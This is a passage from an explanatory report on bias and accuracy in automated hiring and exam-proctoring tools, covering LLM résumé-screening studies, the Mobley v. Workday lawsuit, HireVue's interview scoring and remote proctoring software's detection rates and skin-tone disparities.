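Researchers have studied disability and age less often. In *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024), Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues had GPT-4 compare a résumé with a copy that added disability-related achievements, such as a leadership award. The improved copy should have ranked first every time, but it did so in only a quarter of 60 trials. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (2025), Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan had ChatGPT write tens of thousands of résumés for people with male or female names. Female names led it to produce applicants who were on average about 1.6 years younger and had less experience. When ChatGPT rated résumés, it gave older men the highest marks.

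Newer models have replaced most of those in these experiments, and the researchers wrote their own prompts instead of testing the products that employers buy. Name-swapping also misses most of the proxies described above, because it changes only the name. Software could treat Emily and Lakisha identically and still reject anyone who graduated before 2000.

### The UK audit of recruitment tools

In *AI tools in recruitment* (November 2024), the ICO, the UK regulator, reported on its audits of vendors that had agreed to take part. Some of the tools guessed applicants' gender and ethnicity from their names instead of asking. Others had search functions that let recruiters filter out people with certain protected characteristics.

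A vendor may guess applicants' ethnicity to check whether its software favors one group. The ICO objected that such guesses are not accurate enough for this purpose, and that vendors often made them without a lawful basis or the applicants' knowledge. The surname Lee, for example, is common among people of English, Chinese and Korean descent. If a vendor sorts many applicants into the wrong group, the groups' results will look more alike than they are, and the check may miss real bias. An ethnicity guess is sensitive data under UK law even when it is wrong.

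The ICO made almost 300 recommendations, and the vendors accepted all of them in full or in part. In June 2025 it made automated hiring a priority in its strategy on AI and biometrics. It then examined employers and found that 16 of 37 were probably leaving decisions to software.

### Mobley v. Workday

The main U.S. test of these issues is a lawsuit that Derek Mobley brought against Workday in February 2023. Workday sells the platform through which many large employers receive and process applications. Mobley's allegations appear in the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

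Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse, a historically Black men's college, and has worked in finance, IT support and customer service. Since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday, and he says he was rejected every time. One of the jobs was at Hewlett Packard Enterprise, where he was already a contractor in what he describes as essentially the same role. He applied to the insurer Unum at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m. Some employers also required personality tests, which he believes put people with depression at a disadvantage.

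A rejection at that hour suggests that no person read the application, though a fixed rule could explain it as well as a score, as with Bhaumik's quick rejection by Microsoft. The 100 rejections are also hard to interpret. According to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), the plaintiffs cite testimony that Workday's customers received more than 356 million applications in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, about one for every 13 applications. If each of Mobley's applications independently had that chance, the probability of 100 straight rejections would be less than one in 2,000. But the average includes jobs that take almost anyone who applies. With a 1% chance per application, which is plausible for a popular office job, 37% of applicants would get 100 rejections in a row.

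In July 2024 Judge Lin rejected Workday's argument that discrimination law covers employers but not software vendors. The relevant statutes define an employer to include "any agent" of one, and she held that a vendor can be an agent if employers delegate a traditional hiring function to it, such as rejecting candidates. By contrast, she said, the maker of a spreadsheet that an employer uses to sort applicants by birth date plays no part in the decision. She also considered a vendor that secretly programmed its tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. Employers who didn't know about this could not be liable for intentional discrimination, and without liability for agents it appeared that nobody would be.

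Lin dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency, since Mobley had found the jobs himself. She also dismissed the intentional discrimination claims, because knowing that a tool has unequal effects does not amount to intending them. But she accepted that Workday's software could plausibly have inferred Mobley's race from his Morehouse degree and his age from its date, 1995. The case continued on the theory of disparate impact, which covers practices that disadvantage a protected group regardless of intent.

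### The age claim and its scope

In May 2025 Lin allowed Mobley and four other applicants over 40 to invite others to join the age claim. The invitation covers people aged 40 or over who have applied through Workday's platform since September 24, 2020 and whom its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend. The employer must have received the result, or Workday must have rejected the applicant automatically. People an employer removed using its own criteria do not qualify.

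Workday argued that it does not recommend applicants. Lin pointed to its Candidate Skills Match tool, which compares the skills in a résumé with those in the job posting and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". A "low" label could count as declining to recommend the applicant. Workday also objected that employers choose which features to turn on, that applicants' qualifications differ, and that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in the period. Lin answered that the alleged injury was having to compete on an unequal footing, whether or not a particular applicant would have got the job. At this stage, the plaintiffs did not have to prove that the tools disadvantage older people, because the standard is close to plausibility.

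The age claim also has a legal weakness. Workday argued that the federal age discrimination law lets employees, but not job applicants, sue over disparate impact, and it could cite rulings from two federal appeals courts elsewhere in the country. Lin rejected this argument in March 2026, the trade publication HR Dive reported, and in July she refused to let Workday appeal the point immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. A higher court could still side with Workday after a final judgment.

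The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces these laws, backed Mobley early in the case. But in April 2025 President Trump ordered it to stop using disparate impact in enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Private plaintiffs can still sue, because the order binds agencies.

### "Proxy indicators" of disability

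Another plaintiff, Jill Hughes, who has asthma and has survived cancer, brought the employment gap from the Bayes example into the case. Lin dismissed her disability claim in March 2026 but let her revise it. The revised claim alleges that hiring algorithms can pick up "proxy indicators of illness or health-related limitations", such as medical leave or patterns that look like treatment and recovery. On June 22 Lin allowed the claim to proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, three lawyers who write for employers, explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that the dispute was about whether Hughes had permission to add these allegations. Lin decided that Hughes did, but she did not find that Workday's software detects illness.

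In the same ruling, Lin held that California's anti-discrimination law can apply to people who live and seek work elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Under that law a vendor is liable for its own conduct, so the plaintiffs do not have to first prove that a particular employer broke it. She dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants, which the plaintiffs had added without permission, and a claim about Workday's hiring of its own staff.

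Workday calls the lawsuit false, and a spokesperson said its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits" (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). That could be true without refuting Hughes's claim, because software can treat an unbroken work history as a qualification. If Candidate Skills Match only compares lists of skills, a graduation year or an employment gap might never affect its result. Older applicants could still lose points if they learned their trade with tools that are no longer popular, but that would be harder to argue.

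Workday also says that it tests its products rigorously for harm to protected groups, but the plaintiffs cannot check this claim. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protects the test data because Workday's lawyers had selected the data in order to give legal advice. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that the judge also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data. The plaintiffs must try to get that data from the employers, some of which have told them to ask Workday.

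The company's other main defense is that its customers make the decisions. HR Dive quotes a spokesperson saying that customers "maintain full control of their hiring processes". How much that control protects applicants depends on whether recruiters depart from the software's advice. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) ran an online experiment in which 528 people chose candidates with simulated AI recommendations. Without advice, or with neutral advice, participants chose candidates of different races at similar rates. When the advice favored one race, they followed it in up to 90% of cases. Real recruiters may be more independent, because the participants were not choosing future colleagues.

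On September 14, 2026, the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify the case as a class action, which would cover affected applicants without each of them having to join. Workday opposed this on November 10 and also asked her to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that its AI scored them. It also says that the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation and did not analyze age, because the data they obtained contain no ages. Without ages, the plaintiffs may themselves have to rely on proxies such as graduation year.

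Workday also notes that applicants reported rejection or silence both from the 112 employers that had turned on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence either way, because most job applications end that way. Comparing how often older and younger applicants got through, with and without the features, would give much stronger evidence. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

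### A right to reasonable inferences

Mobley and the others need to show that a group was disadvantaged. Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, who study law and data ethics at Oxford, propose protecting the individual from the inference. In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), they argue that European data protection law regulates the data people hand over much more closely than what companies conclude from that data.

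In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice held that the legal analysis in a Dutch immigration file was not itself personal data, so the people it concerned had no right to see it under data protection law. In 2017 the court held that an Irish accountancy candidate's exam answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data, but that he could not use the right to correct errors to change his answers. By similar reasoning, an applicant might be able to see a guess about her reliability without being able to have it corrected.

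The proposed right would cover "high-risk" inferences, which threaten someone's privacy or reputation, or which are hard to verify but are used in important decisions. Before using one, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant to the decision, and whether the data and method are accurate and statistically reliable. The person affected could then challenge an unreasonable inference. An employer that predicted reliability from employment gaps would have to justify using them and show that they predict reliability. At present, the applicant would have to discover the practice and challenge it.

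Wachter and Mittelstadt acknowledge that the right would have to be balanced against trade secrets, freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business. A vendor could object that fully explaining its method would help competitors copy it and applicants game it. Employers have also always relied on hunches about people, and requiring them to justify every one would be unworkable. The right partly avoids this problem because it covers only high-risk inferences drawn by software. A more basic problem is that "reasonable" and "acceptable" are vague. Tests can show whether an inference is statistically reliable, but regulators and judges will disagree on the moral question of whether a college's prestige is a fair basis for judging someone.

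It is also unclear how much the right would add, because the GDPR already requires personal data to be accurate and used fairly. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that information from which others can deduce someone's sexual orientation, such as a partner's name, counts as sensitive data. If courts applied that reasoning strictly to hiring, a résumé that lists a long medical leave or a historically Black college would receive the same protection. Nearly every résumé contains such information, so a strict reading could make ordinary recruitment very difficult.

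The proposal works best when software records an inference, such as an ethnicity guessed from a name. A model that lowers scores for employment gaps may never record that anyone is disabled, so the employer could truthfully say it had inferred nothing about an applicant's health. The applicant would have to challenge the score itself as an inference about her future job performance, and the employer would have to show that the gap was a reasonable basis for the score.

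## Job interviews recorded and scored by software

An applicant who gets past résumé screening may next be sent a link to an interview in which she answers recorded questions on her webcam, with no interviewer present. A recruiter may watch the recording later, or software may score it first. Utah-based HireVue helped create the market for these "on-demand" interviews, and Fortune (2021) lists Target, Amazon, Goldman Sachs and some school districts among its known customers.

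### How a recorded answer becomes a score

HireVue first turns speech into text with Rev.ai, another company's transcription service. HireVue's *AI Explainability Statement Summary* (2022) describes the next steps. A language model, which HireVue adapted from public models by Google researchers, turns the transcribed answer into a list of numbers, much as résumé software turns a résumé into an embedding. A regression then converts the numbers into a score for a competency such as teamwork. In its simplest form, a regression multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

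score = *w*₀ + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

The *x* values describe the answer, and the software learns the weights from past ratings. HireVue's own interviewers gave more than 125,000 ratings to over 30,000 earlier answers, about four for each answer, and training looks for the weights that come closest to reproducing them. HireVue's *Artificial Intelligence + Hiring* adds that the company penalizes a model during training if its scores differ significantly between demographic groups. In effect, the training minimizes

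prediction error + *λ* × gap between groups,

where a larger *λ* shrinks the gap but may make the scores match the ratings less closely.

A high score therefore means the applicant's words resemble answers that trained raters liked. If the raters preferred polished speakers, the model will also score those speakers higher, even for a job that involves little talking. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment research, lists this among the risks of automated interviews. Employers can instead train a model on their current staff's performance, which is closer to what they want to know, but that data covers only people they chose to hire.

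The effect of the score depends on the employer. HireVue's *Explainability Statement* (2022) includes a sample workflow with three tiers. The recruiter advances applicants who score 67% or more. She watches the interviews of those who score between 36% and 66%, then advances, holds or rejects them. She holds or rejects those who score 33% or less, and watches their interviews only if there are too few other applicants. HireVue emphasizes that the hiring company makes the final decision. But a recruiter who rejects someone in the lowest tier without watching the interview relies only on the score, which is hardly meaningful human involvement by the ICO's standard.

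On a help page for customers, HireVue gives two reasons why a model and a recruiter may disagree about an applicant. One is that the model predicts better because it is "non-biased" and compares more data. The other is that the model may have scored the applicant too high or too low, and HireVue notes that each model has an estimated error rate. The first reason claims too much, because a model that learns from human ratings can learn the raters' biases.

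### The end of facial analysis

HireVue's software used to analyze applicants' faces as well. On November 6, 2019, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American privacy group, complained about this to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. HireVue claimed that its tools could measure qualities such as "cognitive ability" and "emotional intelligence". EPIC called the tools unproven, invasive and prone to bias.

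EPIC's *In re HireVue* also accuses the company of falsely denying that it used facial recognition. The denial may have been accurate if the term means matching a face to a name, as it often does. But EPIC relied on a broader FTC definition that covers collecting facial data, and an applicant who read the denial could easily have concluded that the software ignored her face. EPIC asked the FTC to stop the scoring until HireVue changed its practices and to make the company publish its algorithm. Bloomberg Law reported that the FTC confirmed it had received the complaint but declined to comment further.

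On January 12, 2021, HireVue announced that it would stop relying on facial analysis. EPIC (2021) notes that the company acknowledged the public outcry. HireVue also said its research had found visual analysis much less useful than other data for most jobs. If so, applicants had given up data about their faces for little gain in accuracy. The software continued to score speech and word choice.

Six Illinois residents sued HireVue over interviews from the earlier period under the state's biometric privacy law, which requires companies to get consent before collecting data such as face geometry. HireVue argued that nine of the ten interviews in the case had collected no visual data, according to Bloomberg Law's *HireVue Attempts to Escape Biometrics Suit Over AI Interviews* (2022). A former executive said in a sworn statement that most customers do not use the scoring tool and that only one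 plaintiff, Max Ellithorpe, had encountered it.

In *Deyerler v. HireVue, Inc.* (2024), Judge Jeremy Daniel of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois could not use that statement to decide whether the complaint described a violation, because at that stage he had to accept the plaintiffs' account. He let most of the case continue. HireVue argued that a separate Illinois law on AI analysis of video interviews applied instead of the biometric law, but he saw nothing to stop both from applying. He declined to rule yet on the company's argument that it was covered by an exemption for financial institutions because it served health insurers. He dismissed the claim that HireVue had profited from biometric data, because the plaintiffs had alleged only that it sold software.

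The case ended without a ruling on whether HireVue had measured anyone's face. Judge Daniel rejected another motion to dismiss in November 2025, and two months later three applicants and HireVue jointly ended the suit, according to Bloomberg Law's *Job Seekers Drop HireVue Lawsuit Over Biometric Data Collection* (2026). If the executive was right, five of the six original plaintiffs had sued over a scoring tool that never assessed them. Scored and unscored interviews can look the same to applicants, so they cannot tell which kind they are taking unless someone tells them.

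### Errors in transcribing speech

Once software scores only the words, the quality of the transcript matters more. Engineers measure it by the word error rate:

word error rate = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

Here *N* is the number of words the person said, and *S*, *D* and *I* are the numbers of words the software substituted, deleted and inserted. HireVue's *AI Readiness Guide* puts Rev.ai's average rate in English below 10%.

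Some groups of speakers fare worse than this average. Sheard's 2025 study of how employers use AI hiring systems, *Algorithm-facilitated discrimination*, cites one vendor's own figures, as summarized in a news report in the AI Incident Database. The vendor's error rate was below 10% for English speakers in the United States and between 12% and 22% for non-native speakers with accents from other countries, with the highest rate for speakers from China. In a two-minute answer of 300 words, a 10% rate means 30 errors and a 22% rate means 66.

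The harm from a transcription error depends on which words the software gets wrong. Confusing "a" with "the" changes almost nothing, but if "I led the audit" becomes "I let the audit", the scoring model loses the evidence of leadership. *Automated Speech Recognition Bias in Personnel Selection* (2025) tested how much such errors affect automated interview scores. Commercial services transcribed some groups less accurately, including people who spoke English as a second language, but this did not lead to meaningful bias in the scores. The result makes sense if a transcript with scattered mistakes still contains most of an answer's vocabulary and topics. It is less reassuring for people whose speech the software can barely transcribe.

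### The complaint against Intuit and HireVue

D.K., a Deaf and Indigenous woman, worked in customer service at Intuit, a financial software company. When she applied for a promotion to seasonal manager, she had to complete a HireVue interview. In March 2025, the American Civil Liberties Union, the legal group Public Justice and others filed a complaint on her behalf against Intuit and HireVue with Colorado's civil rights agency and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission.

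Public Justice's *D.K. v. Intuit/Hirevue* alleges that the transcription software does not accurately capture the words of people with accents, such as D.K.'s deaf accent, and that it works worse for non-white speakers. HR Dive reports that D.K. had asked for captions written by a person so that she could follow the instructions and questions, and that she alleges she did not get them. She did not get the promotion, and the feedback advised her to "practice active listening". In her account for the ACLU of Oklahoma, D.K. calls the comment "deeply offensive" and faults the people who interpreted the results as well as the software.

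Both companies rejected the complaint as meritless. Intuit said it provides reasonable accommodations to all applicants. HireVue said Intuit had not used HireVue's AI scoring in this interview. If that is correct, the allegation of a biased score fails. A faulty transcript could still have misled a recruiter, because HireVue (2025) uses a Google service to transcribe on-demand interviews, including those it does not score. The allegation about captions does not depend on scoring.

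There appears to be no published error rate for deaf speakers on HireVue's system. Without one, an employer cannot tell from the average error rate whether the system works for an applicant like D.K., and she cannot easily show that it doesn't.

### Interviews conducted by a voice agent

In a newer form of automated interview, a voice agent talks with the applicant. It transcribes what the applicant says, uses a language model to compose the next question, and reads the question aloud with a speech generator. Unlike software that plays recorded questions, the agent can respond to the applicant's answers.

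The best evidence on such interviews comes from Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*. They worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company hiring customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European clients. Between March and June 2025, they randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications to three groups. A human recruiter was to interview 13,557 applicants, a voice agent was to interview 40,103, and the other 13,396 could choose between the two. The agent followed the recruiters' interview guide and told applicants at the start that it was an AI. In every group, applicants also took a language and analytical test, and a human recruiter reviewed the interview and made the decision.

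| Share of all applicants in the group | Human interviewer | Voice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after one month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

For every 1,000 applicants, the voice agent led to about ten more offers and eight more people still in the job a month later. The gain in retention came from more people starting, since 82% of those who started stayed for a month in both groups (626 of 763 and 2,172 of 2,653). Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* describes a 6% advantage in retention among people who started the job, but the paper's figure covers everyone who accepted an offer, including those who never turned up.

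Most of the firm's recruiters had not expected the agent to do better. Jabarian and Henkel think it gathered more relevant information, because its interviews covered a median of nine topics, compared with five in interviews by humans. Recruiters may also have been more lenient toward interviews they had not conducted, since they gave more of these a middle score instead of a low one. But leniency alone should have produced weaker hires, and Jabarian and Henkel report in a 2026 revision that the new hires were no less productive.

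Of the applicants who made a choice, 78% picked the voice agent over a person. Convenience probably explains some of this, because the agent could interview them at any hour. The procedure may also have raised the share, because the agent itself called applicants who had not chosen within a certain time, explained how it worked and asked them to choose. Those who picked the agent scored somewhat lower on both tests than those who picked a person.

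About 5% of applicants assigned to the agent ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI, and the system failed in another 7% of interviews. In a survey, applicants rated AI and human interviews similarly overall but found the agent less natural. Fewer reported gender discrimination by the agent (3.3%) than by human recruiters (6.0%), but only 14% of those invited completed the survey, and the 6.0% represents about 20 people. Refusal may be a bigger problem elsewhere. In two field experiments, *Better Together* (2025) found that AI-led interviews produced better shortlists, but three-quarters of the invited candidates did not complete the interview.

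In the Philippine experiment, software interviewed the applicants but humans still judged them, so it does not show that a HireVue-style score is accurate. The setting also probably favored the agent, because the jobs required fluent English and the researchers describe the Philippine accent as close to a typical American one. Jabarian thinks voice agents currently suit structured, high-volume hiring best. After the study ended, he accepted an unpaid post as chief AI economist at the recruitment firm.

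A voice agent can also collect information that a résumé leaves out. PSG asks recruiters in its guide to follow up on gaps in employment, and the agent mimics their follow-up questions. An applicant who answers truthfully may mention an illness or a pregnancy. The employer then has a recording and transcript of something it would otherwise have had to infer from dates.

### The EU ban on inferring emotions

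An applicant's voice may also suggest how nervous or bored she is. Since February 2, 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited companies from selling or using AI systems that infer emotions in the workplace and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* apply the ban to recruitment and to student admissions. The guidelines do not bind courts, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the Act.

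The Commission reads the AI Act's ban on inferring emotions as covering only inferences from biometric data, meaning measurements of the body or behavior such as facial expressions, tone of voice, posture and typing rhythm. Under the Act, these measurements count as biometric data even if they can't identify the person. Inferences from written text fall outside the ban. An employer may not use software to judge from an applicant's voice that she lacks enthusiasm, but the ban does not stop the employer from using software to draw the same conclusion from a transcript of what she said.

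The AI Act gives two main reasons for its ban on emotion recognition. People express emotions differently across cultures and situations, so software cannot read them reliably, and workers and students are in a weak position to resist. The second reason applies just as well to software that scores interview transcripts.

Under the guidelines, software may detect that someone is smiling but may not infer that she is happy. HireVue's former claim to measure "emotional intelligence" would be harder to classify, because emotional intelligence is a lasting trait, not a feeling. A tool that estimated this trait by first inferring emotions from the face would probably break the rule.

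It is less clear whether the ban covers intentions, such as an applicant's plan to leave after a few months. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out that the article mentions only emotions, while the Dutch data protection authority reads it as covering intentions too. The Forum also finds it unclear whether the ban applies to a system that can infer emotions only as a secondary function. This could matter for voice agents that an employer bought only to ask questions, if the models behind them can also detect an applicant's mood.

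## Remote exam proctoring

Remote exam proctoring is the supervision of students who take an exam on a computer outside an exam hall, usually at home. Universities use it for course exams, and professional bodies use it for licensing exams such as the bar exam. Its use grew quickly in 2020, when the Covid-19 pandemic closed exam halls. Like an applicant in a recorded interview, the student sits alone in front of a webcam, but the software looks for signs of cheating instead of scoring the answers.

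In live proctoring, a person watches the student during the exam; in recorded proctoring, a person reviews a recording afterwards; and in automated proctoring, a person checks only the moments that software has picked out (Kwapisz, Ackerman and colleagues, 2025, *Surveillance and Disability in Online Proctored Exams*). Many products combine these methods.

### From the identity check to the suspicion score

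The session begins with an identity check. Students at Cleveland State University held an ID card next to their face so that a proctor or a program could compare the two, according to the federal court decision in *Ogletree v. Cleveland State University* (N.D. Ohio, 2022). Some vendors collected more, according to the privacy group EPIC, which in December 2020 asked the attorney general of the District of Columbia to act against Respondus, ProctorU, Proctorio, Examity and Honorlock. EPIC's *In re Online Test Proctoring Companies* alleges that ProctorU confirmed identity with facial recognition and typing measurements, and that Examity captured an image of the student's ID and created a digital "signature" from her keystrokes. A vendor could therefore hold a copy of a student's ID and her biometric data before the exam began.

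The student may then have to scan the room with the webcam to show that nobody else is there and no notes are within reach. An Honorlock room scan took about a minute, and the company kept the video for a year, according to *Court Blocks AI-Assisted Proctoring*, a news item on the Cleveland State case. The video may also show family members, medicine or letters on the desk.

Next, the software locks the browser so that the student cannot open other websites or programs. Some products need deep access to the computer to do this. In *Watching the watchers*, Burgess, Ginsberg and colleagues (2022) reverse-engineered four products (Examplify, Exam4, Electronic Blue Book and ILG Exam360) that more than 90% of the 180 US law schools they surveyed were using. Most of the products installed a service with full access to the user's activities. During the exam, logs that the computer had made beforehand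 went to the vendor's servers. The service stayed on the laptop after the exam unless the student removed it, and students often did not know this. The researchers found ways around all the protections against cheating and reported the weaknesses to the vendors.

A lighter tool, such as Proctorio's browser extension, has less control over the computer. This is better for the student's privacy but makes some kinds of technical cheating harder to detect.

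During the exam, the software records the camera, microphone and screen, and often keystrokes and mouse movements. The vendor usually stores the recording. Cleveland State told the court that its vendor strictly controlled access and that it knew of no data breach. Proctorio says in *No Social Media Magic* that its encryption prevents even its own staff from seeing students' data.

Software then searches the recording for suspicious events. Honorlock flagged phones, open textbooks, a second face, talking, phrases such as "Hey Siri", dimmed lights, and looking away from the screen before answering. The EU's ban on inferring emotions in education would rule out software that infers guilt or nervousness from a student's face, but the European Commission's guidelines allow software that only tracks where the student is looking.

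Proctorio turns these events into a "suspicion level" from 0 to 100. Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues (2021) explain in *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio* that the level combines weighted measurements with a count of "abnormalities". The measurements include sound, head and eye movement, copying and pasting, and leaving the room, and the instructor can change the weight of each. An abnormality is a way in which the student differs from the average of the group taking the exam. By default, a level up to 35 counts as low and 60 or more as high.

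The instructor can change the weights even after the exam. One student's recording scored 36 with the default settings and at least 60 with either of two stricter profiles, so the same behavior could be rated slightly or highly suspicious. Because the software compares each student with the group, a student can also look abnormal just by moving differently from her classmates, for example because of a disability.

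Finally, a person decides what to do about the flags. Honorlock can alert a live proctor during the exam, while with other products the instructor reviews the results afterwards. An instructor with 200 two-hour recordings has 400 hours of video and will mostly watch what the software marked. The staff who reviewed recordings for Bergmans and colleagues found watching full videos so boring that they all switched to the highlights. Human review therefore catches some false positives but rarely catches a cheater the software missed.

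### How much cheating the software detects

Bergmans and colleagues had 30 computer science students at the University of Twente in the Netherlands take a mock exam under Proctorio. They asked six to cheat in ways of their own choosing and five to act nervously, while the other 19 behaved normally. Six staff members reviewed the recordings without knowing who had which role.

With Proctorio's default settings, none of the six cheaters reached a suspicion level of 60. Three were in the medium range, but the two highest levels, 51 and 49, belonged to honest students. The staff caught one cheater and wrongly suspected one honest student. The Technical University of Eindhoven recommends always reviewing the recordings with the top 20% of suspicion levels, and only one of the six cheaters was in that group under the default settings. Stricter settings moved two more cheaters into the group, with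 levels of 60 or above, but the staff who reviewed their recordings cleared both. The researchers, knowing who had cheated, then looked for settings that would expose each cheater, but found no combination that worked for three of them.

The experiment had only six cheaters and 24 honest students. A tool that catches 39% of cheaters would miss all six about one time in 20, so the true detection rate could be well above zero. The absence of false positives is equally weak evidence, because a tool that wrongly flags 12% of honest students would flag none of the 24 about as often. The cheaters were also unusually skilled, could plan together and had no grade to lose. Proctorio's spokesperson, David Lux, referred Motherboard, a technology news site, to three other studies with larger samples from several disciplines.

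These objections limit how far the result applies to ordinary students. But universities would most like the software to catch skilled and determined cheaters, and the experiment suggests that it is unlikely to do so. None of the six tried casual cheating, such as sitting next to a friend, which is easier to detect.

### Deterrence, access and cost

Proctoring software that catches few cheaters may still discourage cheating. Most of the Twente students believed that proctoring would prevent cheating, and Bergmans and colleagues compared the software to a placebo, which helps because people believe in it.

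Several older studies found lower scores under proctoring. Alessio, Malay and colleagues compared 147 students in different sections of one online course, and those under proctoring software scored 17 points lower on average. Dendir and Maxwell (2020) followed 648 students in two online courses before and after webcam proctoring began and found a drop of 10 to 20 points. If scores drop because students cheat less, proctoring protects honest students from unfair competition.

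Stress could also lower scores. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026) warns that the score difference between the groups in Dendir and Maxwell's study may reflect a mix of cheating, stress and other changes between terms. An earlier experiment by Hylton and colleagues found a gap of only 3%, which they attributed to anxiety, although the unproctored students also spent 30% more time on the exam.

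Other evidence suggests that cheating had less effect on results. Chan and Ahn (2023) compared unproctored online scores with the same students' supervised scores in 18 courses and found a correlation of 0.59 (1 would be a perfect correlation). They concluded that cheating was either not widespread or not very useful. However, a correlation depends on how students score relative to one another, so it would not reveal cheating that raised everyone's score by the same amount.

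Flags are hard to interpret because nobody knows well how common cheating is. As in the earlier exam example, the rarer cheating is, the more often a flag is wrong. In a review of surveys by Newton and Essex (2024), 29.9% of students admitted to cheating in online exams before the pandemic and 54.7% during it. These figures may be too low because people underreport misconduct, but they count students who have ever cheated in an online exam, not the share who cheat in any one exam.

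Remote exams also help people who can't easily travel. One student told Kwapisz and colleagues that she had taken a quiz in the hospital, when in the past she would have had to miss it. Writing for the exam company PSI, Dalrymple (2026) argues in *Remote or in person, assessments must be secure, fair* that several layers of security can widen choice and access without weakening trust in the results. PSI sells such exams, but students also say that remote exams improve access.

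Automation reduces what universities pay people to watch exams, but the software can be expensive and someone still has to review the flags. Bergmans and colleagues suggest a different compromise, in which a human proctor watches a small group live and nobody records it. They expect this to deter casual cheating as well as Proctorio does. It would take more staff time, but no vendor would hold hours of video from students' bedrooms.

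### Skin tone and facial software

In 2020 the law student Areeb Khan tried to log in to a practice bar exam on Examplify. The software told him it could not identify his face because of poor lighting. The Christian Science Monitor's *Online exams raise concerns of racial bias in facial recognition* reports that he tried again in the brightest room of his New York apartment, the bathroom, and came to suspect that his dark skin was the problem.

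Proctoring software uses facial technology for two tasks, and either can fail without the other. Detection checks whether a face is in the picture, and the software may flag a student whose face disappears. Matching compares the face with a stored photograph to check the student's identity.

Yoder-Himes and colleagues at the University of Louisville studied detection in real exams. For *Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software* (2022), they collected Respondus Monitor's reports on 357 students in four science courses in fall 2020. They sorted the students into three groups by skin tone, using a photograph from the start of each exam.

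| Average per student | Darker skin (41 students) | Medium skin (187) | Lighter skin (129) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags in the exam | 6.07 | 1.91 | 1.19 |
| Flags for a face missing from the picture | 4.79 | 1.39 | 0.83 |
| Share of exam time under a flag | 7.64% | 3.33% | 1.56% |
| Share of exam time with a face detected | 78% | 87% | 92% |

Men and women received similar numbers of flags overall. Women with the darkest skin received the most, 5.6 times as many as women with lighter skin. Students with darker skin were also more likely to receive a medium or high "priority score", which instructors can use to decide whose recording to review.

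The researchers then watched the 298 videos still available and found no significant differences by race or skin tone in possible cheating, noise or movement. Students with darker and medium skin more often had the light behind or beside them, which may explain part of the gap, but the researchers considered this difference too small to explain all of it. They saw possible cheating in 12 videos, none of which showed Black students, and the software had given eight of the 12 a low priority score.

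The size of the gaps is less certain than their existence. A few students with dozens of flags can raise the average of a group of 41, though the researchers used statistical tests that are less sensitive to outliers. They judged skin tone by eye, and two raters chose exactly the same shade on the original six-point scale only 47% of the time, so the study uses three broad groups. The results describe the 2020 version of one product, which Respondus may have improved since. The study also did not track what instructors did with the flags. According to the university, the software was never the main evidence in a reported cheating case and served as supporting evidence in three, but instructors told the researchers that they often handled suspected cheating without reporting it.

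Burgess and colleagues identified the publicly available model that Examplify used to match faces and tested it on four collections of photographs. On average, it failed to recognize the same person in 11% of comparisons, with a range from 0.7% to 22% depending on the collection. At the average rate, about 110 of every 1,000 honest students would be stopped at their first login attempt. A more lenient model would stop fewer honest students but let in more impostors. One alternative failed to recognize only 2% to 4% of people but accepted the wrong person in 42% to 83% of comparisons.

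Examplify could also repeat the check during the exam if the institution chose, which raises the chance of a false alarm. If each check wrongly fails 2% of the time and the software makes 20 independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%. The real figure could be lower, since a student whose face the software handles well will tend to pass every time, but the false alarms would then fall repeatedly on the same students.

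The racial differences in error rates varied with the set of photographs. On one set, Examplify's model failed to recognize 20% of Black people and 13% of white people. On another, the rates were almost equal (23% and 22%), and on a third, the rate was higher for white people (1.1%) than for Black people (0.57%). Burgess and colleagues recommend avoiding facial recognition in exams, and having several diverse reviewers check the results where institutions insist on using it.

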